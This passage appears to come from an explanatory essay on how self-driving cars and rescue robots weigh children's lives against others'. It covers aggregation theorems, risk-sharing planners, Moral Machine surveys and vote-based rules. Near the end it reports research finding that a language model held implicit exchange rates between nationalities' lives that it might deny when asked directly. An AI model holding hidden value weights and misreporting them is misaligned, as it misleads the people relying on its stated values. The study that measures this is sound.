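- Each person's preferences between risky options satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. Among other things, she ranks the options consistently, and if she prefers one to another, she still prefers it when both come with the same chance of some third result. A utility function can then represent her preferences, so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.
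- Society's ranking of risky options satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, society is too. This is a Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

It follows that society's ranking must take this form, apart from a constant:

social value = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + … + wₙ × Uₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is a fixed weight. If society must also prefer an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, the weights can all be positive.

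The result is surprising because adding doesn't appear in any of the premises. It holds because expected utility is an average over possible outcomes. An even chance of two outcomes has a value halfway between theirs, both for each person and for society. Under the Pareto condition, an outcome's value for society can depend only on people's utilities. A quantity that depends only on those utilities, and averages over outcomes in the same way they do, has to be a weighted sum of them.

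The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose that Sarah and Spooner each have a utility of 0 if they die and 1 if they live. A ranking that gives both of them a weight of 1 satisfies every premise, and so does one that gives Sarah a weight of 4.1 and Spooner a weight of 1. The scale is arbitrary too. If Sarah's utility ran from 0 to 100 instead, dividing her weight by 100 would leave every decision the same. Her preferences show which risks she would take with her own life, but not how that life compares with Spooner's. Designers have to get that comparison from another source, such as a count of life-years.

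Critics of adding can therefore accept the mathematics and reject a premise. Taurek denies that society has a ranking at all, since he could understand an outcome being worse for somebody but not its being simply worse. Limited aggregation violates the second premise, because its rankings can go in a circle. With the earlier numbers, six lost arms outweigh a death and 61 broken ankles outweigh six lost arms, yet a death outweighs any number of broken ankles. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the Pareto condition as applied to people's prospects. They think that even if all the parents prefer the vaccine that kills about 1,000 children, their agreement carries little weight when everyone knows that the choice will turn out terribly for some of them.

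Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to society. If saving one person is exactly as good as saving another, the axioms imply that tossing a coin between them is no better than picking one. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better because it gives both people a chance. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber accommodate this view within Harsanyi's framework by letting a person's final welfare depend partly on the chances she had. Someone who dies after losing a fair toss is then slightly better off than someone who dies without having had a chance.

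### The price of a lottery

When two people have the same chance of survival, tossing a coin to choose between them doesn't lower the expected number of lives saved, and even Parfit thought that something would be gained by it. At the river, a coin toss would lower that number. The table is based on the same assumption as before, that neither Spooner nor Sarah can survive without help.

| Rule | Chance that the robot goes to Sarah | Sarah's chance of living | Spooner's chance of living | Expected lives saved |
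|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better odds | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0.45 |
| Lottery in proportion to survival chances | 20% | 2% | 36% | 0.38 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 0.28 |
| Lottery that equalizes their chances of living | 80% | 9% | 9% | 0.18 |

Over 100 such accidents, the proportional lottery would save about 7 fewer people than always choosing the better odds, and the coin toss would save 17 fewer. Taurek wanted to give each person an equal chance to survive, but the coin toss only gives them an equal chance of being the one the robot tries to save. Giving them an equal chance to survive would mean sending the robot to Sarah four times in five, which would save about 27 fewer people than always choosing the better odds.

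Every percentage point that a lottery adds to Sarah's chance takes about 4.1 points from Spooner's. This ratio equals the break-even weight in the expected-value calculation, so someone who gives the two lives equal weight can justify a lottery only if fairness has value in itself. For the coin toss, fairness would have to be worth 0.17 of a life each time.

In return, the lottery gives Sarah a real chance and shows that the robot didn't dismiss her because she was harder to save. Parfit thought this kind of gain was usually too small to justify the loss. He agreed that it is in a way unfair for someone to lose because of where he happens to be, but he called this bad luck and argued that "making more depend on luck will not abolish bad luck". Scanlon rejected lotteries weighted by group size for a related reason. He saw no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" once a rescuer has given every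 person's claim its full importance.

In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor thinks that numbers and equal chances both matter, and that people don't have to choose between them. A robot could apply this by using a lottery only when the odds are close. If Spooner's chance were 45% and Sarah's 43%, tossing a coin would lead to one more death per 100 accidents on average. It would also reduce the effect of biased estimates. If a robot slightly underestimated children's chances, it would choose against the child in every close case by following the higher number, but in only half of them by tossing a coin. The robot would have to draw only once, or it might dither like Winfield's.

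Taurek's island example suggests another way to judge whether a coin toss is worth the lower chance of saving someone. People who were equally likely to be in either position at the river would prefer the robot to try to save whoever had the better odds, because each would then have a 22.5% chance of living, compared with 14% under a coin toss. But children may not be equally likely to be in either position. If they usually have the worse odds, because they are smaller or because a harness holds them in their seats, they are like the people at the south end of the island, and a rule that always favours the better odds will regularly choose someone else over them.

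## Planning algorithms that share out risk

A planner can avoid always favoring the same people if it accounts for both the total risk of each path and how that risk is divided among road users. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote such a planner at the Technical University of Munich and described it in a 2022 preprint. They wanted cars to share out risk fairly throughout ordinary driving, and they treated a forced choice as an extreme case of the same task.

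### From possible paths to one choice

The planner repeats four steps throughout a trip. First, it generates a set of possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on each one. A neural network predicts where the other road users are likely to go, and the spread of its predictions gives the chance of a collision. The planner multiplies this chance by an estimate of harm, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for the worst:

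risk = chance of collision × harm

Harm depends mostly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If A and B are the two road users, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions:

change in A's speed = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car traveling at 10 meters per second hits a 30 kg child who is standing still. Her speed changes by 9.8 meters per second and the car's by 0.2, so nearly all the harm is hers. An 80 kg adult's speed would change by 9.5, so mass hardly distinguishes a child from an adult. A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

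harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × change in speed − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit one set of constants for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on the area of impact. The result tracks the probability of a serious injury. For each person, the planner uses the riskiest moment on a path.

Second, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that limit, the car stays behind the cyclist. The planner can still choose a path above the limit when there is nothing better, so it always has a path to follow, which an absolute limit can't guarantee.

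Third, the planner scores each path at the highest level available. In ordinary traffic, the score covers risk, comfort and progress toward the destination. If no valid path exists, only risk counts. Fourth, the car follows the path with the best score for one time step, and the planner starts again.

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average gap + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

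Each w is the weight of a principle, and no person has a separate weight. The average risk applies the expected-value rule with everyone counted equally. The average gap is the difference between two people's risks, averaged over all pairs, so it penalizes a path that puts most of the danger on one person. The greatest harm is the worst injury anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the maximin principle and trace it to Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The exponent γ is at least 1, and raising it makes the term smaller, to account for such injuries usually being improbable. The last term discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

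### Braking or swerving

Suppose that a child runs into the road, and the car can brake in its lane or swerve toward a cyclist. These risks are invented:

| Path | Child | Cyclist | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in lane | 0.12 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Swerving | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The planner's principles disagree about which path is better.

| What the planner minimizes | Braking | Swerving | Better path |
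|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.13 | 0.14 | Braking |
| Average gap between two people | 0.08 | 0.04 | Swerving |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.12 | 0.08 | Swerving |
| Total risk, with the child's risk halved | 0.07 | 0.13 | Braking |
| Total risk, with the child's risk doubled | 0.25 | 0.16 | Swerving |

Braking has a lower total risk than swerving by only 0.01, so the planner would swerve if it multiplied the child's risk by anything above 1.1. It would also swerve, without any special weight for her, if it weighted equality as heavily as total risk. With those equal weights, average risk and average gap together come to 0.123 for braking and 0.087 for swerving.

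The third row protects the worst-off person in the usual sense, but the planner's maximin term compares harms without weighting them by probability. Suppose the child's 0.12 comes from a 20% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6, and the cyclist's 0.08 comes from a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8. The cyclist's harm is greater because a swerving car loses less speed. If these are the worst harms on each path, the maximin term favors braking, even though the child faces the highest risk.

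It would also dominate the other terms. If γ is 1 and all the weights are equal, the costs are 0.72 for braking and 0.89 for swerving. The planner would not swerve until the exponent reached about 15. So an engineer who chose γ for technical reasons could determine which of the two people the car endangers.

The maximum acceptable risk could settle the choice before the planner compares costs. If the limit were 0.10 for any one person, braking would exceed it and swerving would not, so the planner would swerve. If the limit were 0.05, both would exceed it, and the planner would choose between them on risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues leave this limit and the weights open, and suggest that society should agree on them.

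### Discounting a child's risk because she caused it

The responsibility discount subtracts a fraction of each person's risk, from 0 to just below 1, so a value of 0.5 halves that person's contribution to the average. To check whether someone has broken a traffic rule, the planner maps the area that person could legally reach. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner can assign them responsibility for it. A child who runs into the road where pedestrians must wait would be outside her legal area.

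In the example, halving her risk widens braking's advantage in total risk from 0.01 to 0.06. With this discount, her life would need a weight above 2.2 to reverse that advantage, so a car minimising total risk would still brake even if the value of her life were doubled. Equality still favours swerving, because the discount changes only the average. A planner that uses only the average and the gap, weighted equally, swerves however large her discount is.

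The formula in the preprint needs a correction before anyone uses it this way. It divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. With three road users, discounting the child's risk by half would subtract more than her risk had added, and the planner would count danger to her as an advantage. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never try to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit, so they presumably meant to divide both.

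Geisslinger and colleagues give two reasons for the discount. It seems fair that people who create a risk should bear more of it, and the discount may deter pedestrians who would otherwise step in front of automated cars, knowing that the cars will stop. Neither reason applies to a four-year-old. She can't be at fault in the relevant sense, as German liability law recognizes, and no cost function will deter her. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with adults, since someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and a car can't be expected to distinguish the two.

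A defender of the discount could instead argue that the cyclist was riding legally and was safe until the car turned toward him. That is a serious reason against swerving, but it would be equally strong if the child had been crossing legally and the car's brakes had failed. It supports a limit on redirecting danger toward bystanders but doesn't justify giving the child's injury less weight.

Engineers could remove the discount for anyone the car labels as a child. But a tall 12-year-old might then lose half her protection if the software classified her as an adult. Removing the discount for all pedestrians would avoid this problem but also give up the deterrent. However, Geisslinger and colleagues describe the abuse only as a possible future problem.

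The discount can also affect children inside vehicles. The planner assigns motorized road users some responsibility based on their vehicle's mass, even when they behave well, because heavier vehicles bring more danger to the road. That may be fair to a driver who chose a large SUV, but the planner has no separate term for her daughter in the back seat, who had no say in the choice.

### What the simulations showed

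Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with two other versions, a "selfish" one that considered only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users didn't react to the car, and they gave the remaining principles equal weights.

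Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to its own car was similar. Harm in the simulated collisions differed less between the planners, and for people outside the car it was about the same. The researchers attribute this partly to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents. The results show that the planner shifts estimated risk as intended, but they give only weak evidence that it would reduce injuries.

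The scenarios weren't about children, and the harm model couldn't have identified a child. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said that researchers had validated the algorithm only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with their research vehicle, EDGAR.

### Ranking people instead of adding up risks

Other designs rank road users explicitly. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed the Ethical Valence Theory for cars in forced choices. In this theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and the claim grows stronger with the severity of the injury a collision would cause them. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how much the public wants the car to protect that kind of person. A "moral profile" determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against everyone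 else's.

The valence gives a child's life a rank rather than a numerical weight. In the sample ranking, pedestrians up to 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers and older passengers. Other adults come last, with pedestrians ahead of passengers. Evans and colleagues based this order on surveys of Western countries. They accept that Germany's ethics commission would forbid it, but suggest that a ranking based on how vulnerable each type of road user is might comply.

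In a simulation of one invented scene, a car must hit a young pedestrian, another car or a wall. A car with the "risk-averse altruism" profile protects the highest-ranked person unless this would risk severe injury to its passengers. A car with the "threshold egoism" profile protects its passengers unless this would severely endanger someone of higher rank.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
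|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall or the other car could severely injure the altruistic car's passengers, so it hits the child despite her top rank. The egoistic car avoids her for the corresponding reason. At the lower speed, neither hitting the wall nor hitting the child counts as severe, and the two cars' choices reverse. The altruistic profile therefore protects the child at the lower speed but not at the higher one, when she is in the most danger. An engineer who read only the ranking would probably not expect this.

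The simulation used a simplified measure of harm and assumed that the car had perfect data on everyone's position and that most maneuvers went as intended 80% of the time. One scene can show how the rules interact, but not how often a real car would face such a choice or how accurately it would estimate the injuries.

A lexicographic planner ranks its goals and considers the second only when paths tie on the first. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a 2020 planner by Hong Wang and colleagues as ranking road users and reducing their collision risks in that order. In the braking case, a planner that put the child first would swerve, while one that put the cyclist or the passenger first would brake.

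Putting the child first amounts to giving her unlimited weight. The car would swerve to lower her risk from 0.021 to 0.020 even if this raised the cyclist's from 0 to 0.9. Engineers could treat small differences as ties, but the planner's choice could then depend on the order in which it compares paths. For example, if differences of up to 0.05 count as ties, a path that gives the child a risk of 0.04 ties with both a path that gives her 0 and one that gives her 0.08, yet the path with 0 counts as safer than the path with 0.08.

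Ranking rules instead of people avoids some of this. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) deals with "rulebooks" that put rules in a strict order, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies a similar ordering to violations. A car could rank avoiding people above staying in its lane without ranking one person above another. A child would get special priority only if someone wrote a rule about children.

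Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, objects to any algorithm that kills a smaller group because of numbers alone, arguing that this disrespects the humanity of the people in that group. Her alternative, which gives the article its title, would probably kill fewer people, though it would not choose on that basis. One rule that would do this is a lottery in which everyone has an equal share of the chances, so that five people would be spared over one five times in six. A designer could favor a child by giving the child a larger share, but it would then be hard to say that the lottery recognized everyone's interests equally. Scharding's argument is philosophical, so it offers no evidence about how a car would drive.

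### Learning to keep risk low

Li and Okhrin trained a planner, EthicAR, by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. EthicAR chooses a target speed, a position in the road and the time in which to reach them. Its training rewards smooth progress and aims to keep a separate "ethical cost" below a limit. That cost gives equal weight to the average risk, average gap and greatest harm from the Munich planner, with no responsibility discount.

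Li and Okhrin say that engineers could add extra weight to that cost for vulnerable road users, which could include children. Their own version treats everyone equally in the cost but not in the reward. The software earns 25 points for reaching the destination, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. An engineer could also set a larger penalty for hitting a child. The effect on the car's driving would be hard to predict, because the software learns from the penalty during training and doesn't use it on the road.

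Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that design choices in the mathematics behind a car's learning matter far more morally than the trolley problem. The 15-point penalty, for example, could affect how closely the car passes every pedestrian, even if the car never has to choose between two of them.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 traffic scenarios that Waymo had recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the ethical version posed an average risk of 0.071 to other road users, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a version trained without any risk cost. The ethical version also had a lower risk to itself than the selfish one (0.029 against 0.041). Under the loosest limit, however, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself (0.025 against 0.031). It is therefore too early to conclude that protecting others usually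 makes a car safer for its passengers.

All of this happened in a simulator, and Li and Okhrin assumed that the car detected everyone accurately. To estimate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, they used the paths these people actually took, with some random error added. These assumptions matter a great deal for children, because a car on the road doesn't know beforehand that a child will run out from behind a van.

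### Risk from the other person's point of view

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the Munich planner calculates risk only from the car's perspective. In their example, a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car may estimate a low risk because its next move is already planned, while the other driver, who is surprised by the move, would estimate a high one. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. This seems too strong, because the planner's formula assigns more harm to a light road user than to a heavy one.

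Their planner estimates both risks for every pair and can minimize the vehicle's own risk ("egoistic"), the risk to other road users ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"). If the figures in the braking case are each person's own risk, the egoistic and collective versions brake. The altruistic version swerves because it ignores the passenger and considers only the risk to others, which is 0.12 if the car brakes and 0.10 if it swerves.

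Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios of merging, turning at junctions and highway driving, seven times each. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put its own car in so much danger. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car, because few good models of this exist yet.

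A designer could multiply a child's risk by a weight, as in any other planner, but this method might protect the child without one. Children are often poor at judging what a car will do. If the planner accounted for this, it would assign a child more uncertainty and probably drive more cautiously. But the planner also drives more assertively around people who seem to have a good view of the car, which could endanger a child who looks straight at the car and still runs in front of it. No scenario tested either possibility.

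Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite a published criticism by Kirchmair and Paulo, who argue that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another. The braking case is an example of such a conflict. A weighted sum can still produce a decision when its principles conflict, but the moral justification for that decision then depends on the weights, and nobody has yet justified a particular set.

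### What is public about cars on the road

The Munich team has published its code, so anyone can check where the code uses a person's characteristics. Much less is public about the cars that already carry passengers. Waymo's answers to NHTSA about children are blank in the public copy, so the public can't tell from them whether the planner receives the label "child", whether that label changes the estimate of harm, or whether the planner gives different people different weights.

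Other disclosures are less direct. Waymo's recall report on school buses showed which of two rules took priority, but not how the cars are programmed to value people. Cruise said it gave children the highest safety priority, which could mean a larger penalty for hitting them, a lower speed near them, or something else. The Waymo recordings that Li and Okhrin used show how traffic moved, but not how Waymo's planner scores its options.

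The German and EU bans on weighting lives don't show what is in any particular company's software, and a planner without an explicit weight might still have learned to treat people differently.

Some critics want more outside control over these decisions. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that companies have strong reasons to program cars to minimize harm instead of always protecting their occupants. In WSJ's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), the philosopher Peter Singer discussed how cars should treat animals. He warned against leaving such moral decisions to the market and called for expert advice and regulation.

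A regulator could test a planner without reading the company's code by running it through the same simulated scene twice, replacing an adult with a child the second time, and comparing the paths. If the paths differed, the planner must be responding to something about the child. The regulator would then have to find out whether the planner gave the child's life a different weight or only predicted that the child would run.

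## Taking the weights from surveys or from trained models

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their planner open and suggested that society should agree on them. Surveys are one way to find out what people might agree on. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions about imaginary crashes from people in 233 countries and territories. The weights could also come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. It can answer the same questions, and its answers imply weights that no engineer chose.

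### How the Moral Machine isolated age

The Moral Machine is a website that opened in June 2016. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups of one to five characters. Users click on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas, two of which test age.

In an age dilemma, as Awad and colleagues explain in their supplementary material, both groups are the same size, and each character has a counterpart of the same sex but a different age in the other group. A boy may face a man or an elderly man, and a man may face an elderly man. The software then varies three other things at random: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These differences balance out over many dilemmas, so any remaining gap should come from age:

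effect of age = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

The effect was 0.49. The shares add up to 1 because the car always kills one of the two groups, so users must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. This preference was among the three strongest, with sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

Much of the effect may come from a willingness to sacrifice elderly people. Users were only 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult. That figure comes from a different set of dilemmas, but it fits the earlier comparison of units, in which a 10-year-old had a much larger advantage over a 75-year-old than over a 35-year-old.

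The preference for the young also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 users by how similar their answers were. The preference was much weaker in an "Eastern" group, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a "Western" group of North American and many European countries. It was stronger in a "Southern" group of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 users who described themselves, dividing people by sex, age, income, education, politics or religion did not produce groups with opposite preferences.

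These users chose to visit the website, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. The dilemmas also treated it as certain that a character was a child and would die, whereas a real planner has only a confidence score and a probability of injury. Users also couldn't choose to make the car brake. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of such surveys, people in another study wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this gave the best result.

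The preference for the young conflicts with the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that refuses to give children special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They don't argue that governments must follow the public.

### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that cars should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Half had to say which of two groups a car should kill, and their answers closely resembled those of Moral Machine users. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", and about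 80% did. The shift was even larger for sex. Of the people forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars they would allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other's also depended on age, sex and status. Almost 90% chose the first car.

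Awad and colleagues objected in a published reply that the wording had made equality look too attractive, because the equality option, unlike the other two, didn't mention killing. They suggested "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" as an equally accurate wording. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

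The reply also included unpublished data from the website. After their 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider between a baby and an elderly person to show how much age should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The 585,531 people who adjusted at least one slider tended to choose the midpoint for social status, although their earlier decisions had favored executives over homeless people. So people could use the sliders to reject a preference they had just shown, but most didn't choose the midpoint for age.

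The sliders are weaker evidence than they look, though. Each one started at a position the website had estimated from the user's own decisions, and the user had just repeatedly chosen between people by age. Restricting the data to people who moved the age slider reduces the influence of the starting point but doesn't remove it.

The two results may also be compatible, because a person can think she would save the child if she had to choose and still not want a company to program that choice into every car. The Australian health survey found a similar gap between people's trade-offs and their stated views. A designer who wants to use the public's weight for a child therefore has to decide which question the public was answering.

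### Children, mothers and virtual cars

Some of this preference appears early in life. In *Who would you save?*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 253 children aged 5 to 10, and their mothers, to choose between two people who differed in age and sex. Even the youngest children valued some people more than others, and they tended to favor their own sex. Older children favored their own sex less. They also favored younger people more, perhaps because they better understood that old people have less time left. A statistical model predicted older children's choices more accurately, which suggests that their choices were more systematic. The study compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up.

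The mothers favored younger people and females. Asking whom to leave behind instead of whom to save changed how strongly they favored the young, although both questions describe the same choice. Engineers would therefore get a different weight from each version.

How a dilemma is presented seems to affect people's choices less than the ages of those at risk. The virtual-driving experiment from 2017 had too few trials with a child against an adult to reveal much about age. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports two larger tests with 85 and 93 people, mostly students. Participants saw some dilemmas as realistic scenes and others as text. Some wore a virtual-reality headset and others used an ordinary screen, and time limits ranged from 1.2 seconds to none. Overall, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about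 10%, and the differences between conditions were small by comparison. In the second test, however, they spared elderly people somewhat more often in realistic scenes than in text.

According to Pucci and Gagliardi's review, participants in what appear to be the same experiments made fewer utilitarian choices under time pressure. But in every trial they chose between one obstacle and another, so they could not save more people by sacrificing fewer.

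This suggests that cheap text surveys measure much the same preference as a simulated crash. However, all of these settings forced participants to choose. Participants also varied widely in how strongly they favored the young, so a designer who wants a single number still has to decide how to combine their answers.

### From answers to a rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a way to do this and tried it on about 18 million decisions by 1.3 million Moral Machine users. Their method has four steps:

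1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of that voter's preferences, which can then score outcomes the voter never saw.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When the car meets a dilemma, use the combined model to choose as the voters would.

The first three steps happen at design time and the fourth at run time. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the fourth step only if no technical solution remains and the law doesn't settle the matter.

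Suppose one voter's answers imply −3 points for each child killed, −2 for each adult killed and −0.5 for swerving. If the car can stay on course and kill a child or swerve and kill an adult, this voter gives staying −3 and swerving −2.5, so she would swerve. A second voter's figures are −2, −2 and −1. He gives staying −2 and swerving −3, so he would stay. Averaging their figures gives −2.5 for staying and −2.75 for swerving. A car that uses the averages stays in its lane and kills the child, because the second voter prefers staying by 1 point and the first prefers swerving by only 0.5.

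People don't always answer consistently, so, as in the 2017 driving experiment, a larger gap between two scores means a more reliable choice:

chance of choosing A over B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. A gap of 0.66 gives 74.5%, the rate at which Moral Machine users spared the younger group.

That rate doesn't mean a younger person's life counts 2.9 times as much (74.5 divided by 25.5). Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about kidney patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient has nine times the value. If everyone valued saving a child only slightly more than saving an adult, the rate could be 100%. To find the multiplier an expected-value planner needs, a survey has to vary the number of people or the chances, for example by asking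 about one child against two adults.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with a model of this type, the outcome with the highest score wins under most common voting rules. At run time, the car can therefore compare scores instead of holding a vote among a million simulated people, so this method could work within a fraction of a second.

Averaging puts minorities at a disadvantage, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They model a population of two groups, each with uniform views. By their formula, if a minority of 30% agrees with the majority on about half of all dilemmas, the averaged rule matches the minority's choice in only 26% of the disputed ones. If the groups agree on just a sixth of all dilemmas, that share falls to 13%. The minority does even worse if people exaggerate their views to pull the average toward them, because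 whenever this behavior reaches an equilibrium, the majority's choice prevails in every disputed dilemma.

Picking one voter at random for each dilemma would give the 30% minority its share of the decisions and remove voters' reason to exaggerate. But whether a child lived could then depend on which voter was picked.

### Three voters and no winner

Counting votes directly can fail in another way. Suppose a robot can make one of three rescues. It has a 30% chance of saving a 10-year-old, a 60% chance of saving a 35-year-old, and a 45% chance of saving two 75-year-olds together. Three voters rank the options by different principles.

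| Voter's principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected life-years | Adult (27.4) | Child (20.9) | Older pair (11.3) |
| Most expected lives | Older pair (0.9) | Adult (0.6) | Child (0.3) |
| Children first, then most expected lives | Child | Older pair | Adult |

Two of the three voters prefer the adult to the child, two prefer the child to the older pair, and two prefer the older pair to the adult. The majority's preferences therefore go in a circle, although each voter's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the 18th-century French mathematician.

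A robot that compared two options at a time and kept the majority's choice would end up with whichever option it considered last, so the order in which its software listed the three rescues would decide who lived. If it compared the child with the adult first, the adult would win and then lose to the older pair. If it started with the older pair and the adult, the pair would win and then lose to the child.

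Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this because their combined model gives every outcome a single score, and a ranking by score can't contain a cycle. With two of the voting rules they studied, removing a losing option also doesn't change the winner. This matters for a car because its list of possible paths changes from moment to moment.

But scores avoid the circle only by using information that the rankings leave out. If each voter above gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third, every option gets 3 points. To break the tie, the model has to treat somebody's preference as stronger. It estimates strength from how consistently people answer, so a voter who applies one principle every time could have more influence than one who wavers on hard cases. The voter who wavers might be indifferent, or might have thought harder about the problem.

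### When most people are wrong

Cycles arise only when people disagree. A second objection to voting applies even when everyone agrees, because a shared opinion can still be wrong. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a website made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might show a racial bias, but that wouldn't be a reason to build that bias into cars.

Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument that combining many people's views may produce better decisions than any one person would make, because individual mistakes cancel out. That could be true of slips such as pressing the wrong button, which happen in both directions, but averaging preserves a prejudice that most people share. Millions of answers to the Moral Machine still showed a preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

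Some philosophers would deny that a culture's settled view could be wrong in this sense. *The Relativistic Car* applies the dispute to self-driving vehicles. Relativists hold that an act can be right for one society and wrong for another, depending on each society's dominant beliefs. If so, a car might rightly favor children more in Brazil than in Japan. Universalists hold that the same rule is right in both countries, whatever people there believe, and that a survey is at most evidence about which rule that is.

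### Weights that nobody set

Language models learn from text that contains many people's opinions, and companies then train them further to be helpful and harmless. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that such models come to place on different outcomes. They gave 23 models pairs taken from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that favored the first option regardless of content would appear indifferent.

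They then gave every outcome an average score and a spread, fitted so that the scores predicted the choices:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((average of x − average of y) / √(spread of x² + spread of y²))

Larger models gave more consistent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a cycle like the voters' above.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each group and fitted a curve:

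utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The logarithm means that going from one life to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. The two curves then show how many lives in one group have the same utility as one life in another. If both groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate is:

lives in group 2 that equal one life in group 1 = e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. The same method could be used to compare children's lives with adults' lives.

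The size of an exchange rate depends heavily on *a*, which measures how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of lives. If the two groups' values of *b* differ by 1.15, one life in the first group equals 1.8 in the second when *a* is 2, and ten when *a* is 0.5. So an alarming rate can come from a large preference between groups or from a weak response to numbers. The second is a different fault, and a rescue robot that had it might give little weight to how many people it could save.

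Like the Moral Machine, this test had no option to answer "equally", so a model with a slight but consistent preference for one group could appear to have a strong one, just as a person could.

### Larger models and longer thinking

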